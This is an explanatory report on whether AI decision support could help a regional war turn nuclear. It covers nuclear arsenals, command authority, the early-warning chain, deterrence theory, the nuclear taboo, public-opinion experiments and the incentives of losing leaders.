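# Could AI help turn a regional war nuclear? Leaders' incentives, deterrence and machine advice

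## What counts as AI-assisted nuclear escalation

Nuclear escalation is the widening of a conventional war until one side uses a nuclear weapon or seriously prepares to use one. In this report, a regional war is a conventional war confined to one part of the world in which at least one party, or a party's ally, has nuclear weapons. Examples include Russia's war in Ukraine and the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and pick out targets. Analysts disagree about whether this makes nuclear escalation more likely, partly because the phrase "AI-assisted" covers several different events.

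### Who has nuclear weapons, and who may order their use

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that there were 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States owned about 83 per cent of these. China had around 620 warheads. North Korea had perhaps 60, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Outsiders now have less information on which to base such estimates because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic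 deployments, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Alliances can bring nuclear weapons into wars between states that have none. Nuclear-armed states may promise to defend their allies with these weapons, and some station them abroad for that purpose. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe.

Those bombs are tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against forces or sites in the theatre of war. They usually have a lower yield (explosive force) than the strategic weapons that threaten an opponent's homeland, but the American bombs can be set anywhere from 0.3 to 170 kilotons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What are Tactical Nuclear Weapons?* The top setting is about eleven times as powerful as the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb. Russia has many more tactical weapons than the United States. In 2026, US Strategic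 Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the Russian number at up to 2,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes this as the first time in more than three decades that the US has disclosed its estimate of the Russian arsenal.

Tactical nuclear weapons matter most to a regional war because a government might think it could use one without starting an all-out exchange. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that smaller yields may make these weapons more useful to armies and less politically objectionable, and therefore more likely to be used. Some also share launchers with conventional weapons. Russia's Iskander system, for example, fires short-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, so an opponent watching the launcher may not know which kind is loaded.

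In the United States, the president alone can order the use of any of these weapons and needs the agreement of neither the military nor Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators. Military leaders give advice, but they must transmit the order if the president decides to go ahead. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers need not obey an illegal order, but the Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

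The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written rule on who can order the use of nuclear weapons to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the decision to the president. Truman wanted to limit his generals, Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The rule also made that decision depend heavily on what one civilian hears and believes in a crisis.

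The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. A separate Executive Council, under the national security adviser, supplies information for the decision and carries out the Political Council's orders. India also declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, though it reserved the option of using them after a major biological or chemical attack. A council gives more people the chance to doubt a faulty report, but it does not guarantee a better decision, because the report can still mislead all of them.

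### How a war turns nuclear

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, a division that SIPRI sets out in its June 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation.

In deliberate escalation, a state means to escalate, as when a government whose army is collapsing fires a tactical nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the state that takes it doesn't expect to cross the opponent's threshold. For example, a raid on an airbase, meant to win the air war, looks to the other side like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that, in SIPRI's assessment, probably have nuclear-related roles. The strikes illustrate how inadvertent escalation could begin, although both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

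Accidental escalation follows from a mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a launch after a false alarm. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts how the world came close to the conditions for such a launch in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack because he thought five missiles were implausibly few for one and knew that the system was new.

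Real cases may be both deliberate and mistaken. A leader who orders a strike because of a false warning chooses to escalate, but does so on bad information, and much of the argument about AI concerns cases like this. Dumbacher reports that most analysts now see miscalculation, or escalation out of a conventional war or crisis, as a greater risk than the massive surprise attack that Cold War planners prepared for.

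Governments use threats both to control these risks and to exploit them. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, as in "if you invade, we will retaliate." Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent do something or stop doing it, as in "withdraw, or we will fire." The difference matters in a war already under way, because a compellent threat requires the opponent to give way in public, perhaps after heavy losses over the disputed ground, while a deterrent threat only requires it to stay put. A state facing defeat may be tempted to use a nuclear weapon, or threaten to, to compel the other side to end the war. A deterrent threat does not have to be nuclear. Dumbacher writes that when Vladimir Putin threatened in October 2022 to use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield in Ukraine, the United States said it would respond with conventional forces.

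Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state can wait if it is confident of that ability, but if it fears a counterforce attack, which targets its nuclear weapons and their command, it has a reason to fire before it loses them.

### Three claims in one phrase

In its most dramatic sense, "AI-assisted nuclear escalation" means a machine launching a nuclear weapon with no human decision. Judging by their published work, most specialists who write on the subject consider this unlikely soon. Kristensen and Korda describe a working assumption that AI's main role in nuclear command is in support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in launch authority. They also stress how secret these systems are. Messmer considers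 even conventional weapons that select and fire on targets with full autonomy a "relatively remote possibility". Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, but steering itself after a human has ordered its launch is different from deciding to start a nuclear war.

A second claim is that a machine informs the leader's nuclear decision. Software might flag an incoming missile, estimate what the enemy intends or rank the possible replies, but a human would still give the order. Specialists disagree about how this would affect the risk of escalation. Messmer thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide, but could also report an attack when there is none.

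The third claim is that AI may speed up the conventional war that leads to a nuclear decision, or change which targets an army hits, and so put a leader in a position he would not otherwise have faced. This could happen even if no AI were used anywhere near the nuclear forces. Of the claims, this one also has the most support in current practice. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, which greatly shortened the time that targeting took. That use of AI is documented, but any effect on the likelihood of nuclear use is an inference, and a contested one.

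It helps to keep these claims separate because a promise of human control, meaning that a person decides on nuclear use, rules out only a launch decided by a machine. It doesn't cover what that person believed, where the belief came from or how long they had to question it. Evidence about one claim is also of little use in judging another. For example, we can't infer much from the use of AI in targeting over Iran about whether any government would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

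Nuclear escalation counts as AI-assisted only if an AI output changed what happened, whether by triggering a launch, altering what a commander or leader believed or chose, or cutting the time available to think. The presence of AI alone is too weak a test. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated detection, and an air force that schedules its repairs with AI could still fight a nuclear war in which AI made no difference. No known case meets the stricter test, and no public account reports that AI has advised nuclear use in a real war.

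### One report, from sensor to leader

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, support the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmit the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites one estimate that the American version consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Suppose a missile rises from Russian territory during a war in Europe. Infrared satellites detect the launch and track the missile, and ground radars look for it as it approaches. Another system combines the data and assesses whether an attack is under way. The assessment must draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that radar can expose a false alarm like the one in 1983, when sunlight passing through clouds fooled the Soviet system, because sunlight does not produce a radar track.

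If the warning passes these checks, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the possible attack and explain the options. An aide always stays near the president with a satchel that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans, ask for an alternative if there is time, or wait. To order a strike, he identifies himself with codes that only he holds. The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for launch.

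All of this may have to happen very fast. A long-range missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A nuclear war that grew out of a regional conflict might allow more time, particularly as American submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate later. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have less time because their missiles have a shorter distance to fly.

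AI could enter this chain at several points, mostly as a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information, proposes options or ranks targets for a human who decides. SIPRI distinguishes between systems that describe a situation, those that predict what may happen next and those that recommend what to do. The task is fairly narrow near the sensors. Agahi describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Predicting the enemy's next move is much harder because radar cannot detect intentions.

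A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI model that is trained on text and responds in text. Some decision-support systems use one. In the chain just described, an LLM could condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page for the conference or draft a list of possible responses. SIPRI warns that the wording of such a text could shape a leader's strategic choices, and that the ease of conversing with the system may lead people to overestimate what it can do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, makes both problems worse. There is no public evidence that an LLM briefs any president on nuclear options.

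By the time of the conference, the president has followed the war for weeks through reports on enemy losses, troop movements and intentions, some of which AI may have sorted or summarised. If he has formed a false picture of the war, it could affect how he interprets a genuine missile warning.

### Four views of the danger

Two of the main positions on nuclear escalation do not depend on AI. The first is that deterrence works because leaders know how much damage nuclear retaliation would do to them, so they will not use nuclear weapons even in a war they are losing. The second is that leaders could use nuclear weapons for human reasons such as fear, misjudgement or the wish to survive a defeat, and that their past restraint does not guarantee they will hold back in future.

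The remaining two camps disagree about what AI changes. Some analysts hold that it adds to the danger by shortening the time for decisions, presenting errors with confidence or making nuclear forces easier to find. Others think that it changes little, or that it helps by catching false alarms and giving leaders more time. Dumbacher gives the second camp some support. She observes that most upgrades in the current US nuclear modernisation replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. However, the likely exceptions she lists are nuclear planning, the integration of intelligence data and early warning, where a machine could inform the leader's decision. She also sees the key AI risk in these areas, where false information could enter the command system.

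A person can hold more than one of these positions. Someone can trust deterrence and still worry that AI will corrupt the information it depends on. People who fear leaders more than machines may welcome any software that gives those leaders ten more minutes to decide. But the argument that AI adds to the danger depends partly on the argument about human motives. Unless a machine launches the weapons itself, a person still has to give the order, so AI can raise the risk only if a leader would give that order in some circumstances.

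## The case that deterrence keeps a regional war conventional

Many political scientists think a leader would almost never have reason to order a nuclear strike in a regional war, because the consequences would far outweigh anything the strike could win. The argument relies on several restraints, which do not all apply to the same wars. Fear of nuclear retaliation protects states that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. States with neither must rely on weaker protections, including the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons whatever their military value.

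### Why retaliation makes leaders careful

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of the argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that nuclear weapons keep the peace because they make the result of a major war easy to foresee. Governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge the likely result. In 1914, Germany and France both hoped for victory even though they believed their forces were evenly matched. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 counting on a series of events that was possible but unlikely. A government that fights with conventional weapons also knows that it will suffer only limited damage even if it loses.

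A government facing a nuclear-armed opponent can see that the war isn't worth fighting without knowing whether it would lose two cities or ten, so even a large error in its estimate of the enemy's forces doesn't change its decision.

Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons would limit any war that broke out. The closer an attacker gets to a major victory, the more likely it is to provoke retaliation, so it can safely pursue only small gains, which don't justify a large risk. The attacker also knows that a state defending its own territory usually cares more about the outcome than the state trying to annex that territory. Both sides would want to pull back for fear that the loser would use larger and larger warheads. Waltz went further in 1988, writing that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero" (quoted in Zatsepina 2025, *Waltzing into uncertainty*).

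Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, explained why this was new in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, written towards the end of the Cold War. In earlier wars, an army generally had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's society. Once both sides have second-strike capability, the loser can still destroy the winner, so neither can make itself safe by winning. Extra warheads therefore add little if enough of the existing ones would survive an attack. Waltz similarly argued that new missiles don't make old ones obsolete the way a new battleship could, because missiles don't have to fight each other. An old missile only has to survive and reach its target.

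Waltz's main opponent was Scott Sagan of Stanford University, who studies how organisations fail. In their book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, they disagree about whether new nuclear states would control their weapons properly. Sagan thinks these states lack the organisation to do so. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on a blog about nuclear policy, calls the debate unfair because Sagan only has to be right once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is a good reason to worry about the long run, but it doesn't show that Waltz is wrong about how deterrence affects leaders' decisions, because much of what Sagan fears would happen without any leader deciding on it.

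Zatsepina objects that states do not all mean the same thing by deterrence. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" means continuously influencing an opponent, in peace and war, with conventional weapons and information operations as well as nuclear forces. She also describes a Russian tradition of deliberate ambiguity and early escalation. An action that Moscow intends as a warning could therefore look to a Western government like preparation for an attack. Even if Waltz's calculation is easy for each side to make, either side could still misunderstand what the other is doing.

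### The leader's choice as an inequality

We can put the different restraints into one inequality. Using a nuclear weapon pays only if:

(s_n − s_c) × V > r × C_r + C_p

On the left, s_n is the chance of success in the war if the leader uses a nuclear weapon, s_c is the chance if he doesn't, and V is the value of success. On the right, r is the chance that someone retaliates with nuclear weapons, C_r is the cost if they do, and C_p is the political and other costs that follow whether or not they do. These other costs might include sanctions, the loss of allies, a conventional attack like the one the United States threatened in 2022, and a precedent that other states could follow.

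The left side measures only the improvement in the leader's chances, so even a very destructive weapon helps little if the leader would probably win without it or lose even with it.

If success is worth 100 and a nuclear strike would raise the chance of it from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected gain is 20. Nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

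| Opponent | r | C_p | Gain from use | Cost of use | Does use pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 100 + 20 = 120 | No |
| Has none | 0.01 | 20 | 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 | No |
| Has none, and political costs are low | 0.01 | 5 | 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Yes |

The chance of retaliation is not zero in the second and third rows because a nuclear-armed ally might step in.

In the first row, the leader would lose far more than they would gain by using a nuclear weapon. Even without the political damage, the loss would be 100 and the gain only 20. A weapon that turned certain defeat into certain victory would gain 100, still less than the total loss of 120. Waltz and Jervis had this situation in mind, and their conclusion holds even if most of the numbers change a lot.

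The margin is much smaller against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, where nuclear use becomes worthwhile once C_p falls below 10. The case for restraint in such wars therefore depends on C_p, and so on whether the political consequences of nuclear use are as severe as people assume.

The first row depends heavily on the chance of retaliation. With C_p at 5, a leader facing a nuclear-armed opponent would gain from nuclear use if he put that chance below 1.5 per cent. Waltz himself gave a reason for such optimism. He thought that the early use of very small warheads might stop escalation, and that the chances of de-escalation were high if a state planned the use carefully and kept it to the battlefield. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critique in The National Interest, described the result as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets". A leader who believes that limited use would stay limited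 has less reason to fear starting it, so this part of Waltz's argument weakens his claim that leaders won't use nuclear weapons first.

The inequality also assumes that the leader treats his country's losses as his own, but a losing leader who expects to be overthrown or killed may not.

### What a nuclear weapon adds on the battlefield

Supporters of this case also argue that the gap between s_n and s_c is small, because nuclear weapons seldom achieve anything on a battlefield that conventional weapons cannot. Accurate missiles can already destroy bridges, airbases and command posts. Armies that fear a nuclear attack spread out, so each warhead hits fewer troops. The attacker may also have to fire close to his own troops or contaminate the land he wants to take.

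Colin Powell, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff during the 1991 Gulf War, writes in his memoir *My American Journey* (1995) that he had his staff work out what nuclear weapons could do to the Iraqi army. They found that seriously damaging just one armoured division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Even a leader with no moral objection would have little reason to use several nuclear weapons for that result.

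The argument is weaker for some targets. Conventional explosives may not reach a deeply buried bunker, and an army massed for a breakthrough is more vulnerable than one scattered across a desert. States are also investing in guided low-yield nuclear weapons, which are more likely to destroy a specific target and might kill fewer civilians. These weapons could both raise s_n and lower C_p.

The argument also leaves out compellence. If a leader fires a warhead to make the opponent stop, s_n depends on the opponent's willingness to keep fighting, which we can't estimate well from the number of tanks one warhead can destroy.

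### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why the United States has refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributed this restraint to a norm against nuclear use that took hold after 1945, first among the public and in diplomacy and later among officials. She argued that American leaders eventually came to see first use as something a civilised state does not do.

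A taboo in this sense does more than add to C_p, because a leader who has fully absorbed it never treats a nuclear strike as an option to be weighed. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul makes the more modest claim that non-use is a tradition resting largely on concern for reputation and precedent. Leaders would keep to such a tradition as long as it served them, so it fits more easily into the inequality.

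States without nuclear weapons sometimes confront nuclear-armed opponents, so they seem to count on some such restraint. *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate*, describes his argument that these states' leaders can examine an opponent's incentives, including the costs of using nuclear weapons, and judge when nuclear use is unlikely. On this view, the weaker side works through the stronger side's inequality before it decides to fight, though it could still get C_p wrong.

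### What surveys suggest about the political cost

Researchers have tested part of C_p by asking the public about imaginary wars. If Americans regarded nuclear use as unthinkable, its military advantages should make little difference to their answers.

In an experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) varied how much more likely a nuclear strike was than a conventional one to destroy a critical target, which amounts to changing s_n − s_c. Participants' willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically as the advantage grew. Those who still opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies. This looks more like Paul's tradition than Tannenwald's taboo, because a large enough benefit could outweigh the fear of a precedent.

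Sagan and Valentino then designed a harder choice, based on the one President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story in which Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war (Stanford News, 2017). The president can send troops on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or try to shock Iran into surrender by attacking the city of Mashhad. Each randomly assigned group read about one version of that attack: a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike killing 2 million, or a conventional strike killing 100,000.

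The researchers asked people which option they preferred, and whether they would approve if the president went ahead with the attack. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 per cent preferred the conventional strike to the ground war, and 55.6 per cent preferred the nuclear strike with the same death toll, about 11 percentage points fewer but still a majority. On the same question, the nuclear strike that would kill 2 million did not get a majority. Approval hardly changed, however. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the summary of a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reports 60 per cent approval for both nuclear strikes.

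The approval figure is more relevant to C_p, because a president considering a strike may care whether voters would punish him afterwards but doesn't need them to choose it in advance. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, concluded that most Americans put protecting US troops and achieving the country's war aims first, even when that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons.

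Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used a version of the same story to test how many American deaths it takes to change people's minds. In the autumn of 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults online, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In every version the United States would win the ground war, but a nuclear strike would end it sooner and save American soldiers' lives. One group read a version with no figure for American losses, while the others read predictions of between 100 and 40,000 deaths.

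Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians rose from 13.8 per cent when respondents were given no figure for American losses to 50 per cent when 40,000 American soldiers were at risk. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose less, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. People paid surprisingly little attention to the number of Iranian dead when American losses were low, and the two strikes had similar support until predicted American deaths reached 8,000.

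Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to psychic numbing, the tendency for feelings about deaths not to keep pace with the number who die. They also scored how punitive people were on eight views, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People with high scores were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with low scores. The smaller strike was supported by 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats, but the gap almost vanished among highly punitive people.

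Later in the survey, everyone could choose among the two nuclear strikes and the ground war. Adding the smaller strike increased overall support for nuclear use among people who had first seen only the larger one, because 100,000 deaths seemed better next to 2 million. Adding the larger strike barely changed overall support among people who had first seen only the smaller one, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. This matters in a real crisis because a leader usually picks from a list of options that other people have drafted.

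### Would public opinion bind a leader?

Taken at face value, the surveys imply that the domestic part of C_p is quite low, at least for an American president fighting an enemy without nuclear weapons. Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to be "a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use in war. In the third row of the table, a low C_p was enough to make nuclear use worthwhile.

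Critics doubt that the experiments measure what would happen in a real crisis. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They instead built an experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election, when people heard challenges to the norm during a bitter party contest. In a real war, opposition leaders, generals and allies would all be trying to sway public opinion. A mock news article leaves most of that out, so a president couldn't safely treat a 60 per cent approval rate as a forecast.

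A more basic reply is that the taboo may restrain leaders even if the public doesn't share it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post responding to an early version of this research, pointed to a divide between the public and the political elite. It observed that hardly anyone in Washington from either party had talked seriously about a preventive nuclear war against Iran, whereas fifty years earlier some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option. If the norm works through officials and advisers, a public survey won't detect it. But the norm then depends on who holds those jobs, and a president can replace most of them.

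*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, accepts that the surveys have produced impressive, if contested, evidence that norms do little to shape public attitudes. But it argues that the theory behind the surveys is too weak to explain why states have not used nuclear weapons or to predict whether they will. Such predictions depend on why leaders hold back. More accurate weapons with lower yields should make little difference if leaders are following a moral prohibition, but could remove much of the restraint if leaders hold back because large explosions kill too many civilians.

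Foreign reactions are another part of C_p. NSC 68, the 1950 paper that shaped much of American Cold War policy, predicted that most Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that there would be more doubt about its justice abroad, particularly in Western Europe (quoted in Schwartz 2024). Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, give less support to the prediction about foreign opinion. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and support was no lower for use by an ally or partner than for use by their own government. But none of the targets in the scenarios had nuclear weapons, and the respondents came from two nuclear-armed states, so we can't infer from the results how people in Germany or Japan would react.

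The surveys weaken the claim that public opposition would make nuclear use politically impossible, but they leave the rest of C_p largely untested. That includes how allied governments would respond, conventional retaliation, and the danger that more states would build nuclear weapons to protect themselves. These consequences could be serious enough to deter a leader whose voters approved of the strike.

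Events have since come closer to the scenario in the survey. The United States and Israel began a major campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 (Freeman Spogli Institute, 2026), and nobody used a nuclear weapon. This fits the case for restraint, but it is weak evidence for a taboo unless a leader faced a choice like the one in the experiments, with tens of thousands of soldiers' lives at stake.

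### The stability-instability paradox

Even if deterrence keeps wars conventional, it may lead to more of them. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, each can fight a conventional war with less fear that it will turn nuclear. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in the 1960s, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox.

Suppose that a state seizes a strip of border land worth 10 to its nuclear-armed neighbour, on the same illustrative scale as before. The neighbour could gain at most 10 from a nuclear response and would lose 120. The attacker can work this out, so a nuclear threat isn't believable, and the neighbour has to defend the strip with conventional forces or lose it.

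Waltz answered that states will not run major risks for minor gains. This stops the attacker only if he thinks the fighting is likely enough to turn nuclear. If the land is worth 10 to him and he would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a one-in-a-hundred chance of nuclear war cancels out the gain. If he thinks the chance is one in a thousand, his expected loss is only 1, and the attack looks attractive as long as he would lose little in the conventional fighting. Greater confidence that nuclear deterrence will keep the war conventional therefore makes the attack more tempting.

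The defender can try to raise the risk, for example by placing tactical nuclear weapons near the front or threatening to use them early. This may discourage the attack, but it also makes nuclear use more likely if the attack comes anyway, because commanders may fear losing those weapons as the enemy advances.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fits both sides of the argument. It broke out despite both countries' nuclear arsenals, as the paradox would predict, and stayed limited, as Waltz would have expected. The overall danger depends on the number of such wars as well as the risk in each. If nuclear deterrence halved the chance that any one war turned nuclear but led to three times as many wars, the total risk would rise by about half.

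## The case that a leader could use nuclear weapons

Against a nuclear-armed opponent, the inequality for nuclear use heavily favours restraint. But it assumes that the leader counts his country's losses as his own, judges the odds soundly and controls what happens next. People who think a regional war could turn nuclear doubt at least one of these assumptions. They also point out that some governments plan to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional war goes badly.

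### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

Countries sometimes keep fighting wars they would be better off ending. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced this to how people hold leaders to account. A head of state usually knows far more than the public about whether a war is wise, so the public has to judge him by the result. The threat of losing office discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. Once a war is going badly, though, the same threat gives the leader a reason to fight on, known as gambling for resurrection, because peace would mean certain removal and another offensive might save him. A football team a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason, since losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

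The incentive is strongest for leaders who would face exile, prison or death after losing office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office regularly, for example after an election, later suffered one of these fates, compared with 80 per cent of those who left irregularly, typically through a coup. International conflict barely changed a leader's chance of a regular exit but significantly affected the chance of an irregular one. Goemans argues that defeat makes coups more likely because the public sees the leader as incompetent and officers fear that post-war reforms will end their careers.

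Some losing leaders have more reason to gamble than others. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes between them. A dictator can often suppress his opponents after a moderate defeat, and an elected leader who loses office usually faces no further punishment. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be punished further whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous, so they gained little by settling early. Wars lasted longer and killed more people on both sides when a mixed regime was losing. Goemans used leaders' expected fates to explain why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing.

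By this reasoning, a leader concedes more readily if losing power will not ruin him. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) also argues this. International justice may have made conceding harder. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) describes research on leaders who presided over mass atrocities. They used to retire abroad without fear of prosecution, but now have to worry that they will be imprisoned after going into exile. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023.

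Suppose that a leader at war with a nuclear-armed opponent expects to die if he is defeated. In the earlier example, success was worth 100 and a nuclear strike raised the chance of it from 0.2 to 0.4, so the gain was 20 and the loss 120. If the leader values his survival at 600 on the same scale, V, the value of success, rises from 100 to 700. The gain is then 0.2 × 700 = 140, which exceeds the loss. The two are equal when V is 600, so he would have to value his survival at least five times as much as everything his country stood to win.

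The result is fragile. If the chance of retaliation rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the expected loss rises to 140 and the advantage disappears. The leader's survival also counts in favour of a nuclear strike only if the strike makes him safer. The generals and officials around him might survive a lost war but not a nuclear one, which gives them a strong reason to overthrow him. If the order to strike added a one-in-ten chance of a fatal coup, that alone would add 60 to the expected loss.

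The research on losing leaders is about why they prolong wars, and there are too few cases of nuclear use to test whether the same motive would lead them to use nuclear weapons. A desperate leader can usually try a conventional gamble first, such as mobilising more men or landing troops behind the enemy's lines.

Analysts most often apply the argument to Putin. After Russia's 2022 mobilisation, the Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for research on Russia, argued that he was more likely to use nuclear weapons the worse his army did. It cited a state-run polling agency's finding that the level of anxiety in Russian society had risen from 30–40 per cent to 70 per cent. But if Russia counts as a dictatorship in Goemans's scheme, Putin could probably survive a moderate defeat.

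Much depends on which defeats Putin would regard as moderate. *Thinking about Vladimir Putin's Thinking*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that the war could affect his fate through his reputation for toughness or the elite's idea of Russia as a great power. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell when he would see a threat to the existence of the Russian state. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Putin believed that he "cannot afford to lose".

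A leader may be more likely to use nuclear weapons when winning than when losing. US intelligence put the risk of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent in the autumn of 2022, when Ukraine was advancing rapidly, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Russia is more likely to go nuclear in Ukraine if it’s winning* (2024) raises the possibility that the risk would be higher if Russia were winning. The United States was winning when it used nuclear weapons in 1945. The inequality allows for nuclear use by the winning side because it depends on how much a strike improves the leader's chances. A strike that raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95 would be worth more than one that raised it from 0.2 to 0.4, and an exhausted enemy might be easier to frighten into surrender.

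### How losing affects judgement

A leader with no personal stake in the war may still take risks that he would have rejected before it started. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. Each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. In one of their experiments, 80 per cent of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the average loss from gambling was 3,200.

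Political scientists have applied this to war. A government that has lost territory may still measure its position against the old border, and so take large risks to win the land back. The enemy may already think of the captured land as its own, so both sides may feel they are trying to avoid a loss.

However, prospect theory supports fears of nuclear use less than this suggests, because Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give too much weight to small probabilities. In their study, 83 per cent of participants chose to lose 5 for certain rather than take a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, much as people pay for insurance. A nuclear strike with a small risk of devastating retaliation resembles this choice more than the one between losing 3,000 for certain and possibly losing 4,000.

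Suppose a leader can either lose 100 by accepting defeat or use a nuclear weapon, which averts the defeat unless the enemy retaliates, in which case he loses 1,000. If he compared average losses, he would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of retaliation. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that a loss of 1,000 feels only about 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 100, because people become less sensitive as losses grow. This alone would raise the acceptable chance to about 13 per cent. But they also estimated how much people overweight small probabilities, and including that effect lowers the acceptable chance to about 7 per cent. A leader who behaved like their participants would therefore be slightly more cautious than one who compared averages.

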